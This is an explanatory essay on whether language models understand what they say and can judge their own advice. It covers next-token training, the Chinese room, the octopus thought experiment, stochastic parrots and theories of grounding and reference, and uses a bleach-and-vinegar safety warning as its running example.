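# Whether language models understand what they say, and whether they can judge their own advice

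## How language models are trained, and what "understanding" might mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, and a model can have anywhere from millions to over a trillion of them. Developers set the weights mainly by having the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on such models. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists disagree about what a model learns from this prediction. Some think it learns only form, the observable words and symbols of language and their order, while others think it also learns at least some of the meaning that people use form to convey.

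Whether language models understand what they say also matters in practice, because people ask chatbots for advice. Some critics argue that a system with no contact with the things its words are about cannot tell whether its advice is sound. Suppose a user asks whether they can mix bleach and vinegar to clean a small bathroom. The chatbot correctly says no and explains that vinegar, an acid, releases chlorine gas from household bleach, and that the gas injures the lungs, especially in a small room with the door shut. One can ask whether the chatbot meant anything by this answer and whether it could tell that the answer was good. Both questions depend partly on how developers make these systems.

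### Predicting the next token

Before text reaches the model, a program cuts it into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Leiden is beautiful in summer", in which the common words stay whole while the rarer "Leiden" splits into "Lei" and "den". A model's vocabulary typically has on the order of 100,000 tokens, according to *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026). Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token in that vocabulary. To generate text, the surrounding software picks one token using those probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again.

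The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Training pushes that product up for real text. Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so developers take logarithms and minimise a quantity called the loss:

L = − Σ log P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

Each term is zero if the model gave the actual next token a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Suppose the training text contains "Never mix bleach with vinegar", each word is one token, and the model has reached the third word. With invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

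| Text so far | Actual next token | Probability | Minus log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never mix | bleach | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| Never mix bleach | with | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Never mix bleach with | vinegar | 0.10 | 2.30 |

The total loss on these three tokens is about 4.6. If an adjustment to the weights raises the probability of "vinegar" to 0.25, the last term drops to 1.39 and the total to about 3.7. Researchers often report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Before the adjustment, the perplexity is also about 4.6, though the match with the total loss is a coincidence. This means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.6 equally likely options for each token.

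Pretraining repeats this adjustment over as many as trillions of tokens and produces a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes base models as good at continuing text plausibly but unreliable at following instructions. Given the bathroom question, a base model might well continue with three more questions about cleaning, as a web page would.

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to expect that a model trained to predict one token at a time can also write coherently over a page. It shows that if some test can distinguish the model's next several tokens from a real continuation, then the next-token loss can still be reduced. Driving the loss low enough should therefore also remove the longer-range differences that such tests detect. This would make the model's text resemble what people write,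 which is sometimes false.

The loss is still central to how at least one leading laboratory thinks about progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that the field's many other techniques mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Because these figures measure prediction of code, they bear only indirectly on household advice such as the bathroom example.

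### What post-training adds

Developers turn a base model into an assistant by training it further. They first train it on example conversations that pair each prompt with a curated answer. Then people compare alternative answers, and developers train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those judgements. They adjust the language model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Sometimes a stronger language model, rather than people, compares the answers.

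Training can use a firmer signal in mathematics and programming, because a program can check whether a solution is correct or whether code compiles. In one method that van Duijn and colleagues describe, the model produces several answers to the same problem, a checker gives each one a reward of +1 or −1, and training favours the answers that did better than the rest. No comparable program can check whether a paragraph of cleaning advice helped the person who asked for it. Training for such advice presumably relies mostly on ratings, and raters judge the text without seeing the bathroom to be cleaned.

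Developers also train many recent models to write a reasoning trace, which is intermediate text that comes before the final answer. Each token of the trace is fed back in as input, so the model can do more computation and solve problems that it could not solve in a single pass through the network. The trace is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer than it appears to be. Millière and Buckner cite experiments in which the logical validity of traces was surprisingly weakly related to whether the answers were right, and in which models trained on nonsensical traces sometimes did better.

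Tools also change what a model can do. The model can output a command, such as a database query, which other software runs before returning the result as text. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes GeneGPT, which connected a language model to online genetics databases and scored 0.83 on a genomics benchmark where models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A claim about what a model can do therefore needs to specify its tools. Lin also warns that post-training alters the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it should not be pictured as a removable filter over a neutral core.

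### Probable sentences and true ones

Linguists distinguish between syntax, which is how words combine into well-formed sentences, semantics, which is what words and sentences literally mean, and pragmatics, which is what a speaker gets across by using a sentence in a particular situation. "Can I mix bleach and vinegar?" is a grammatical question, and its literal meaning is whether the two liquids can be combined, but a user who types it is asking whether combining them is safe. The reply "Yes, they mix easily" would answer the literal question truthfully but put the user in danger.

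A sentence's probability is distinct from its grammaticality and its truth. Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but it was extremely improbable before he made it famous. After "The capital of Germany is", a good predictor gives "Berlin" a high probability, and this prediction is true because people who write about capitals mostly get them right. A false statement can also be probable if people often repeat the error or if the preceding text makes an error likely. After "My grandmother's cleaning trick: mix bleach with", "vinegar" may be an excellent prediction even though the mixture releases toxic chlorine gas, because the pretraining loss doesn't account for what happens to someone who follows the tip.

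### Performance, competence and two kinds of linguistic skill

The chatbot's correct answer about bleach is an example of performance. Competence is the underlying ability that would produce correct answers across similar cases, and Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence of it that further tests can overturn. Warnings about bleach and vinegar are common enough online that a model could reproduce one from memory. A better test would replace the vinegar with lemon juice, or describe a user who has just scrubbed the tiles with vinegar and is now reaching for the bleach. A model can also fail a test despite having the ability, for an incidental reason such as an awkward answer format.

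Research on grammar shows how to run such tests with more control. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should favour "are" over "is", even though the singular "cabinet" is closer to the verb. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner report, models were trained only on sentences whose subject and verb were next to each other. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away, which is hard to explain as copying familiar sequences.

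*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's rules and statistical patterns, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to get things done in the world. Formal competence includes knowing that English allows "a beautiful five days in New York" but not "a days". Functional competence draws on formal reasoning, world knowledge, keeping track of a situation, and social reasoning, none of which is specific to language. Semantics involves both kinds of competence, since combining word meanings into sentence meaning is formal and general knowledge about the things described is functional.

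The evidence for the distinction comes from the human brain. A network of areas, usually in the left hemisphere, responds when people read or hear sentences but not when they do arithmetic or work through computer code. Some people with severe aphasia, who have lost nearly all language, can still play chess and reason about cause and effect. Because fluency and thought are separable in humans, Mahowald and colleagues warn against assuming that whatever is good at language must be good at thinking. They also warn against assuming that a system that reasons badly must be a poor model of language.

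On formal competence, they found models close to human level in English. One model, trained on about as much language as a child might hear, scored 86% on a test of grammatical contrasts, against 89% for people. They judged functional competence patchy, and it often needed specialised further training, which grammar did not. That judgement dates from the period of GPT-4 and is now dated. By 2026, Millière and Buckner had reported that the best models match or surpass people on complex reasoning problems, though with odd failures on simple ones. The distinction between formal and functional competence has held up better than the scores. Good grammar is not evidence that a model has the functional competence to give advice about the bathroom, which requires chemistry, an understanding of how a gas behaves in a closed room, and some idea of why the person is asking.

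"Understanding" can mean more than one of these achievements. Lin separates functional understanding, roughly the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied, experiential understanding that people have, and argues that current models show a good deal of the first in bounded domains but lack the second. This distinction clears up some arguments in which people use the word differently, but it does not settle whether a model's word "bleach" refers to bleach. That question is about grounding, the connection between words and things outside language.

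### The redescription fallacy

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that because developers trained a language model to predict tokens, that is all it does, and it cannot reason or understand. They argue that people who reason this way ignore post-training, which optimises the model for other functions, and confuse the training objective with a complete description of what the system does.

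In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) develop the point about post-training by comparing language models with two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but its makers redesigned it as a toy, so it is now a toy. WD-40 began as a water displacer. Many people use it as a lubricant, but its makers have hardly altered the basic formula for that use, so it is still a water displacer. On this argument, language models are like Play-Doh because developers went on to optimise them for answering questions and giving advice.

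The analogy shows what a model is for, but not that the model is good at it, since a product redesigned as a toy can be a bad toy. If Pachocki is right that later methods mostly harness what pretraining already produced, post-training may account for less of a model's ability than the analogy suggests. (van Duijn and colleagues list the relative importance of the two stages as an open question.) The other mistake then matters more, and the case there is strong. A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate or solve mathematical problems, because those abilities lower the loss on texts that contain translations and solutions.

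Grzankowski and colleagues also argue that token prediction alone cannot explain what a particular system is good at. A system trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice both predict tokens, yet the first does well on questions about pitchers and badly on questions about whisking eggs. A sceptic can fairly reply that the training data explain the difference, but that explanation already appeals to what each network learned as well as to its objective. They also point out that a determined reductionist should go beyond tokens and say that the system only multiplies numbers, and hardly anyone thinks that this description settles what the system can do.

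Murray Shanahan, whom they name as an opponent, may disagree with them less than he appears to. He calls it an engineering fact that models do next-token prediction, and adds that such prediction turns out to be enough for reasoning problems the model has not seen before. "It predicts tokens" correctly describes the mechanism. The fallacy is to treat that description as a limit on what the model can do. Finding out whether a model understands anything still requires examining the trained model, because avoiding the fallacy does not establish that it does.

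A model that learns only from text has only textual evidence about bleach, and nothing in the pretraining loss tests its sentences against what happens in a real bathroom. John Searle's Chinese room and Emily Bender and Alexander Koller's octopus, two thought experiments about handling symbols without access to what they stand for, start from this gap. There are also mathematical limits on what a transformer, the standard network design, can compute without extra steps such as a reasoning trace. Pretraining rewards a match with human writing, including its errors, so any tendency towards truth has to come from the truth of the writing or from later training.

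### One answer, two questions

In the bathroom example, the chatbot said no and mentioned chlorine. Whether it meant anything by "chlorine" depends on what meaning requires. Some theories base meaning on a link between the word and the gas, others on the speaker's intention, and others on the word's role in reasoning. Whether the chatbot can tell that its answer is good depends on what it can do with the answer after producing it.

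Whether a speaker means what it says doesn't settle whether it can judge its own advice, or vice versa. A neighbour who sincerely recommends a dangerous mixture of cleaning products means what he says but doesn't know that the mixture is dangerous. Conversely, a short program could check cleaning advice against a table of incompatible chemicals and flag any conflict. It would sort good answers from bad ones within that small domain, but few people would say that it means anything by "incompatible". Those who think meaning and judgement are linked will reply that the program's judgement comes from the chemists who wrote the table, and that it fails on any question the table doesn't cover. That reply has some force, but it leaves open how well a language model could judge advice in the same way, with far more human writing to draw on.

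"Telling whether the answer is good" can also mean several things. The chatbot might register that its "no" is very likely right. It might reread its answer and notice a fault, such as failing to warn against using the two products one after the other without rinsing. It might fit the answer to the person, who could have asthma, or could have already mixed the liquids and need to leave the room at once. It also might or might not care whether the person gets hurt.

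## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Two thought experiments dominate the case against machine understanding. The philosopher John Searle published the first, the Chinese room, in 1980, when programmers wrote the rules of conversational programs by hand. The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller published the second, the octopus, in 2020, to make an argument about systems that learn from text. The two lead to different expectations about advice, though people often tell them together. Searle's program gives perfect answers and understands nothing, whereas Bender and Koller expected a system that learned only from text to give bad answers once someone needed help in a new situation.

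### The Chinese room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*, imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions, and he uses the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the characters' shapes. The rules are so good that readers of Chinese take his replies for a native speaker's. If someone passes in the question about bleach and vinegar, he returns a correct warning about chlorine gas without knowing that he has warned anybody. A computer running the same program has nothing that Searle lacks, so if following the program does not make him understand Chinese, it does not make the computer understand it either.

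Searle later compressed the reasoning into what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* calls his "derivation from axioms":

1. Programs are formal: they manipulate symbols by shape alone (syntax).
2. Minds have contents: thoughts are about things (semantics).
3. Syntax by itself neither constitutes semantics nor suffices for it.
4. Therefore, running a program is not by itself enough for having a mind.

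The room supports the claim about syntax and semantics because the man inside has all the syntax and still doesn't know what any of the characters mean. Searle aimed the argument at "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands. He did not object to using programs to simulate thought, as meteorologists simulate weather, and he did not deny that a machine could think. But he held that any mechanism producing intentionality, the property of being about something, needs causal powers equal to the brain's, and that a program alone does not supply them.

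The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion, that programming a computer may make it appear to understand language without real understanding, from a broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. The narrow conclusion is enough to cast doubt on whether language models understand language. It would apply to any of them, however they were trained, because a trained network is still a program that someone could in principle work through by hand.

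### The systems reply and the robot reply

According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands Chinese, and the man is only one component, like a processor in a computer. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

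A defender of the reply can hold that the memorised program would be a second understander running on the same brain, whose knowledge the English-speaking man could not report. Searle thought this absurd, but no single neuron in his head understood English, so a part's ignorance cannot show that the whole is ignorant. This doesn't establish that the system understands, only that the man's report of his own ignorance doesn't settle the question. The scale of modern models also makes intuitions about the man less trustworthy. A network that uses a trillion weights for each token needs roughly two trillion arithmetic steps to produce it, which would take a person about 60,000 years at one step per second. Slowness does not create understanding, but few people can claim reliable intuitions about whether such a process would understand.

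Proponents of the robot reply accept that a program shut in a room understands nothing, but argue that putting the computer in a robot with a camera and arms would connect its symbols to the things they stand for. Searle answered that they had already conceded that manipulating symbols is not sufficient, because they added causal contact with the world. He also argued that this contact does not help, because the camera's output reaches the man in the room as more symbols. Even while processing a picture of a bleach bottle, the man would see only numerals.

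Jerry Fodor, a leading developer of the theory of mind that Searle was attacking, agreed that running the right program is not sufficient but thought Searle was wrong about the robot. Fodor argued that the right kind of causal connection between a symbol and a thing could give the symbol content, even if the man inside doesn't notice the connection. This seems the stronger position. Eyes also send information as electrical pulses, and people can still think about bottles. Searle would answer that brains have causal powers that computers lack, but his Chinese room argument includes no independent account of those powers.

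If Searle is right, a model that processes photographs of the bathroom understands no more than one that has only read about bathrooms. Bender and Koller's argument is narrower because it concerns learning from text alone.

### The octopus on the cable

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding, Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They message each other by telegraph through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it is extremely good at spotting statistical patterns. It learns which words occur in similar contexts, and in time it can predict how B will respond to almost anything A sends. Then O, who is lonely, cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

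Small talk goes well because O can send the sort of remarks B used to send. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B instructions for building one, and asks how the build went and how to improve the design. O cannot build a catapult and would not recognise a rope or a coconut. But B used to praise A's projects, so O sends praise. A may well be satisfied, but A supplies the meaning by reading a stock compliment as an opinion about the catapult.

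Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and urgently asks how to turn them into a weapon. A useful reply requires connecting the words "bear" and "sticks" with actual bears and sticks, and reasoning about how sticks could be used against a bear. Bender and Koller conclude that O fails to give such a reply.

The octopus can chat, but A's request for advice about the bear exposes it. A also asked for advice about the catapult, and O's empty answer passed because nothing happened to A as a result. The catapult case may be closer to everyday use of chatbots than the bear case. A user who gets warm, plausible and useless suggestions for a low-stakes project has little reason to suspect anything.

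The argument behind the story has three premises:

1. The input from which a language model learns is form only.
2. Meaning is a relation between form and communicative intent, which is what a speaker wants to get across.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from one side of it.
4. Therefore, a language model cannot learn meaning from its input.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so any dispute has to be about whether they are true.

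#### Is the input form only?

The premise was roughly true of a model trained in 2020 on only web text. Van Duijn and colleagues argue that later systems weaken it. Some models take in images and audio, and agents (models that act through software tools) receive the results of their actions. An agent that deletes a file and then cannot open it gets feedback on its use of "delete". However, this feedback mostly reaches the model as text, and it changes the weights only if developers later train on the record. Van Duijn and colleagues know of no test of whether such feedback changes what a model represents.

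Post-training also uses something besides text found online. When a rater prefers an answer that warns about chlorine, the model gets a signal about what people want from such an answer. In the lecture *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”*, Bender (2026) argues that comparisons with children are misleading because children learn language in rich social interaction. A rating is a poor substitute for that interaction, but it is more than form, so the octopus argument, taken strictly, applies only to the pretraining of today's chatbots.

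#### Does meaning relate form to intent?

Bender and Koller define meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E contains expressions and I contains communicative intents. They define understanding an expression as recovering the intent paired with it. They also recognise a separate conventional or "standing" meaning, which an expression keeps whenever it is used.

Bender uses an exchange in her lecture to show why she thinks standing meaning is only the beginning. One person wonders whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. The other says yes. She concludes that he thinks she should take the umbrella, and he protests that he never said so. The word "yes" does not settle who is right. Listeners have to combine the words with common sense and a guess at the speaker's purposes.

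Millière and Buckner's *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) connects the argument to the same distinction, using the terms "linguistic meaning" and "speaker meaning". The distinction limits what the premise can prove, because a model might have no intentions of its own and still have learned what "chlorine" and "releases" conventionally mean. Recognising other people's intentions also differs from having intentions, since one can work out why a user is asking about bleach without wanting to tell the user anything. Philosophers who identify meaning with a word's role in reasoning, or who think that speakers can inherit reference from their community, reject the definition altogether.

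#### Can a relation be learned from one side?

Suppose a two-column table pairs its entries arbitrarily. Someone who has only the left column cannot work out the right column, however long they study it. Stevan Harnad makes a similar point when he compares the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary.

But text is an unusual left column, because people wrote it while looking at the things in the right one. They mention chlorine alongside coughing, closed doors and calls to poison centres because those things go together in the world. A learner could recover much of the world's structure from such patterns, even if it never matched a word to a thing. So the premise is true of arbitrary pairings but doubtful for language. Potts, Icard and colleagues (2021), in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, looked for a decisive reason why models of this kind could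 never understand language and found none, though they also thought it far from obvious that such models could. In a 2022 survey cited by van Duijn and colleagues, about half of researchers in natural language processing agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in a non-trivial sense.

### What happened to the predictions

Bender and Koller gave the bear prompt from their octopus thought experiment to GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. It produced fluent continuations that would not have helped anyone facing a bear. They also asked it to complete "Three plus five equals". It did badly, and they argued that no pure language model could solve the problem.

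The arithmetic prediction failed almost at once. In 2020 OpenAI reported that GPT-3, trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers almost perfectly after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. The bear prompt is no longer difficult either. A current chatbot will typically tell A to stop running, back away slowly, look as large as possible and keep the sticks for a last resort, and it may ask what kind of bear it is. This is better advice than A requested, because making a weapon is not the best use of the time.

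A defender of the octopus argument can reply that O had only the islanders' messages, whereas a chatbot's training data include many pages on bear safety, so the chatbot may be repeating advice from people who had met bears. This reply is fair, but it concedes much of the argument. If enough text about bears makes up for never having met one, O failed because it had read too little, not because it had only text to learn from. The better test is an unusual combination that no page covers, and the evidence from such tests is mixed.

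The other defence is that the user still supplies all the meaning, as A did with the catapult. This protects the claim that O means nothing by its words, but not the prediction that O's advice will be bad, because advice that works would save A whether A or O supplied the meaning.

### What assertions can teach

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* (2021), Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues replaced the thought experiment with a mathematical question. Bender and Koller had also discussed a learner that sees only program code and has to work out what the programs do. One objection was that code contains clues, such as the test "x = 3; assert x == 3". Programmers expect their tests to pass, so the tests show which expressions have the same value. Ordinary language contains similar clues. "This cat is the cat that Mary owns" identifies one animal in two ways, and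 people are presumably somewhat more likely to write such a sentence when it is true.

To see how far these clues could go, Merrill and colleagues gave an imaginary learner perfect access to them. Write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, where a context is the text on either side. An assertion query takes two expressions and a context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

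The learner may make any finite number of queries and must then assign each expression a representation. A second procedure, which cannot make queries, compares two representations in a given context. The learner "emulates" the language if this comparison always correctly determines whether the expressions have the same value.

#### When assertions are enough

Emulation is possible when the language is strongly transparent, meaning that an expression has the same value wherever it can validly occur. Simple arithmetic is like this: "2+6" is worth 8 in any sum. The proof is a recipe:

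1. List all possible strings in a fixed order.
2. Go down the list, asking whether each string has the same value as the target expression.
3. Stop at the first "yes" and use that string's position in the list as the representation.

The search must end because the target is on the list. "2+6" and "4+4" get the same position because the same string is the first match for both, while "2+7" gets a different one.

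The learner can sort expressions into groups with equal values, but it does not learn that the label shared by "2+6" and "4+4" has any connection to eight objects. Merrill and colleagues accept that if meaning is picking out objects in the world, a system with no grounding lacks it by definition. They ask whether such a system can at least reproduce the relations among meanings. In the bathroom case, this would include treating "household bleach" and "sodium hypochlorite solution" as interchangeable in a warning.

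#### When they are not

The negative result uses a family of small programming languages, each with a hidden number M, which may be infinite. Each program contains a visible number n and a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than M. The learner has to determine whether leq() and True have the same value for every n.

Suppose that it makes its queries and that the largest n it tries is 1,000. Every answer is "same". Those answers fit an infinite M, but they also fit an M of 1,001:

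| n | leq() if M = 1,001 | leq() if M is infinite |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | True | True |
| 1,000 | True | True |
| 1,001 | False | True |

Because the learner receives identical answers in both languages, it must represent the expressions identically in both, and in one of them it will be wrong about n = 1,001. Trying larger numbers doesn't help, because for any finite set of queries there is an M just beyond the largest number tried. So no procedure can emulate every language in the family.

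In their abstract, Merrill and colleagues attribute the difficulty to expressions whose values change with context, which are common in natural language. For example, "it" in "don't mix it with vinegar" can be almost any cleaning product. The impossibility result also depends on M being unknown, n having no maximum, and the learner being allowed no errors. As they note, each language in the family is easy to emulate if the learner already knows M, even though the value of leq() still changes with n. If n has a maximum, the learner can find the cut-off by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a maximum of one million. Under their definition, a learner fails if it makes a single mistake in a single context, a standard no human speaker meets. They suggest a version that tolerates errors as future work.

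A more basic reason to doubt that the theorem supports the octopus argument is that finite evidence does not settle a rule that covers unlimited cases, even for a grounded learner. A person who watched the programs run, with full access to screen and keyboard, would also see only finitely many values of n and could not rule out an M just past the largest.

In other respects the model makes the learner's task easier. The query function always answers correctly, whereas the web contains false information, such as dangerous cleaning tips. The model also leaves out everything outside the text, so "the dog" would have to refer to the same dog regardless of who is speaking and what is in the room. Merrill and colleagues expect these complications to make natural language harder to learn than their toy languages, and they say that they prove nothing about natural language. The positive result may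 be more useful here, because it shows that one side of a relation can carry enough information to recover much of the relation's structure, which the octopus argument denies.

### Stochastic parrots

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues expressed the conclusion about form in the phrase "stochastic parrot", which spread far beyond linguistics. They described a language model as stitching together sequences of linguistic forms from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine but "without any reference to meaning". They also wrote that the text it generates is not grounded in communicative intent, a model of the world, or a model of the reader's state of mind.

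Most of the paper is about subjects other than meaning. Bender summarises it as an inquiry into the risks of ever larger models, including environmental harm, financial costs, undocumented training data full of dominant viewpoints, and synthetic text that misleads people or reproduces oppression. The paper uses the image of a parrot to explain how such text can mislead readers, who automatically look for a mind behind fluent language even where there is none.

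Over five years, people came to use the phrase as a verdict on artificial intelligence in general, although the original definition covered only language models. Two of the paper's authors published clarifications in 2026, Margaret Mitchell with *No, AI Is Not a Stochastic Parrot* in March and Bender with *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* in May. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to treating "AI" as one thing, because the label covers protein-structure predictors, chess programs and much else besides text generators. She has not softened her view of language models. Her February lecture still describes the octopus as an intelligent learner that has access only to form and learns only patterns in form.

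Salvaggio (2026) reads the definition sentence by sentence in *🎯🦜*, drawing on Mitchell's clarification, and also takes the claim to be about what the generated text is grounded in. On this reading, the claim does not describe the whole product, which may include search, stored facts about the user and other software. A chatbot with access to a live timetable can correctly report that a train has left, but Salvaggio thinks this changes little about meaning, because the train's state reaches the model as text. This argument is close to Searle's answer to the robot reply and has the same weakness, in that it is hard to say what kind of input would count. For agents, Salvaggio's *on flocks* uses "stochastic flocks", meaning groups of interacting models, instead of the parrot.

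### What could count against the claim

The three things that the 2021 definition denies to generated text are open to evidence to different degrees.

Researchers can test whether the text rests on a model of the world. They look inside a network for an internal state that mirrors some domain, change that state and see whether the output changes to match, as they have done with models trained on board games. A positive result counts against the definition as written, at least for that domain. Salvaggio proposes that a language model has a model only of its own closed world of language. That would save the definition, but anyone who defends it this way concedes that the network contains something for the text to be grounded in.

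The same kind of test applies to the claim that language models have no model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this the hardest of the three denials to accept, because post-training adapts text to an imagined reader. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which two small models read stories about a character who holds a false belief. Researchers could read the character's belief from the models' internal activity, separately from the true state of affairs, and altering the corresponding activity changed how well the models answered questions about beliefs. This shows that a network trained on text can keep track of what somebody else believes, but it is only indirect evidence about readers, since the belief belonged to a character in a story and not to the person typing.

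Salvaggio writes that a dog can go to church but cannot be Catholic, and likewise that a model can produce the scaffold of communication without taking part in it. If communicative intent requires a person who wants to tell someone something, no output, however good, could count against the claim that models lack it. The claim may still be true, but it gives no basis for predicting whether a model's advice will be good.

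Bender has also made a testable claim. In a lecture covered in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, this is "just by chance", and compared asking one to consulting a Magic 8 Ball. Taken literally, this is wrong, because training has improved models' answers and could not improve an 8 Ball's. She may mean that nothing in the process is designed to make the output correct. That reasonably describes pretraining, and to some extent the training on ratings that shapes household advice, but not the training in mathematics and programming, where answers are checked.

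Some evidence supports the parrot comparison. van Duijn and colleagues report that GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was probable but only 13% of the time when it was improbable, although the procedure is the same. Later reasoning models did much better, but the probability of the answer still affected them. Models trained on "A is B" have often failed to infer "B is A". For instance, they could name a celebrity's parent but not the parent's celebrity child. Yet they make the same reversal easily when the fact is in the prompt, which suggests that the problem is more in how training stores facts than in how well models grasp the relation. In other experiments, models correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then failed to write one. A chatbot with that kind of gap could explain why mixing acids and bleach is dangerous and then suggest a cleaning routine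 that uses vinegar straight after bleach.

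## What grounding is, and whether a model's words refer to things

Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary can look up a word, but will find only more Chinese words, which are themselves defined in Chinese. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used this case in 1990 to explain the symbol grounding problem. If a system handles symbols only by their shapes, how can the symbols be about things in the world without a person to interpret them? Harnad proposed connecting some symbols to things through the senses. A learner who can pick out horses and stripes by sight can learn "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes". People can learn most of their vocabulary from definitions like this, provided they learned some words another way.

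Language models turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and training moves the vectors of tokens that occur in similar contexts closer together. "Bleach" therefore ends up nearer to "disinfectant" than to "violin", whereas the symbols in the programs of 1990 had arbitrary shapes. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that Harnad's problem survives this change, because relating numbers to each other doesn't connect them to the world any more than relating symbols to each other does. They ask whether a model's vectors and outputs have intrinsic meaning, which is meaning that doesn't depend on a reader's interpretation. The question arises because a photocopied warning means what its author meant, but a chatbot's warning about bleach and vinegar may be a sentence that nobody has written before, with no author whose meaning it could repeat.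 Coelho Mollo and Millière leave aside the further question of whether the model understands the sentence.

### Five kinds of grounding

Researchers use "grounding" for several different connections, and Coelho Mollo and Millière separate five of them:

| Kind | What it connects | A system that has it | A system that lacks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state with the thing it is about | Brain cells that detect edges in a visual scene | Ants whose tracks in the sand happen to spell "Paris" |
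| Sensorimotor | A word with the speaker's own perception and movement | A footballer who links "football" with kicking and the sight of a pitch | A model trained only on text |
| Relational | A word with other words | A model trained only on text, which links "bachelor" with "unmarried" | A smoke alarm, which has only one signal |
| Communicative | What one speaker means with what another takes them to mean | Two people who check that they are talking about the same cleaning product | A recorded station announcement |
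| Epistemic | Words with a store of facts | MYCIN, a 1970s program that searched medical rules to diagnose blood infections | A random sentence generator |

When a company advertises a chatbot as "grounded", it usually means epistemic grounding, in that the software searches documents before it answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding can solve Harnad's problem, because the other four kinds of grounding connect representations with other representations. A link between the word "football" and a mental picture of a football does not explain what makes the picture about footballs. Likewise, MYCIN's rules about bacteria cannot give its diagnoses meaning unless something gives the rules meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, so that a model could learn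 it from text.

This treats Harnad's proposal a little quickly, because a camera pointed at a bleach bottle is in causal contact with the bottle itself. Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, notes that sensorimotor grounding can mean this direct contact as well as a link between words and images, and that Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that reference requires it. Their account also requires some causal link to the world, so it makes more sense to treat sensors as one way of providing that link and ask whether text can be another. Cojocariu (2026), though a critic, agrees in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’* that referential grounding is the kind that matters here, but considers the problem unsolved.

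### Borrowing reference from other speakers

Most people who say "chlorine" could not identify a sample of it and know little chemistry, yet they are talking about chlorine. In the 1970s, the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained such cases with a causal-historical theory of reference. Somebody first attaches a word to a thing, in what Kripke called a baptism, and other speakers pick up the word from one another. A later use refers to the thing at the start of the chain, whatever the later speaker believes about it. Many people know of Giuseppe Peano only as the discoverer of certain axioms of arithmetic, which Richard Dedekind discovered first. Kripke pointed out that when these people credit Peano with the discovery, they are still talking about Peano and saying something false about him. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms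 because other people in his community could tell them apart.

As Millière and Buckner recount, Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this theory to language models. The words in a model's training text have histories, and the history of "chlorine" runs back to Humphry Davy, who named the gas in 1810. If a model's use of the word continues that chain, the word refers to chlorine, even though the model has never encountered the gas and may get facts about it wrong. This holds only if the model counts as part of the linguistic community, and it is not obvious what would qualify it. But if learning the words from members is enough, even the octopus's word "coconut" could refer to coconuts, because it picked up the word from people who had handled them.

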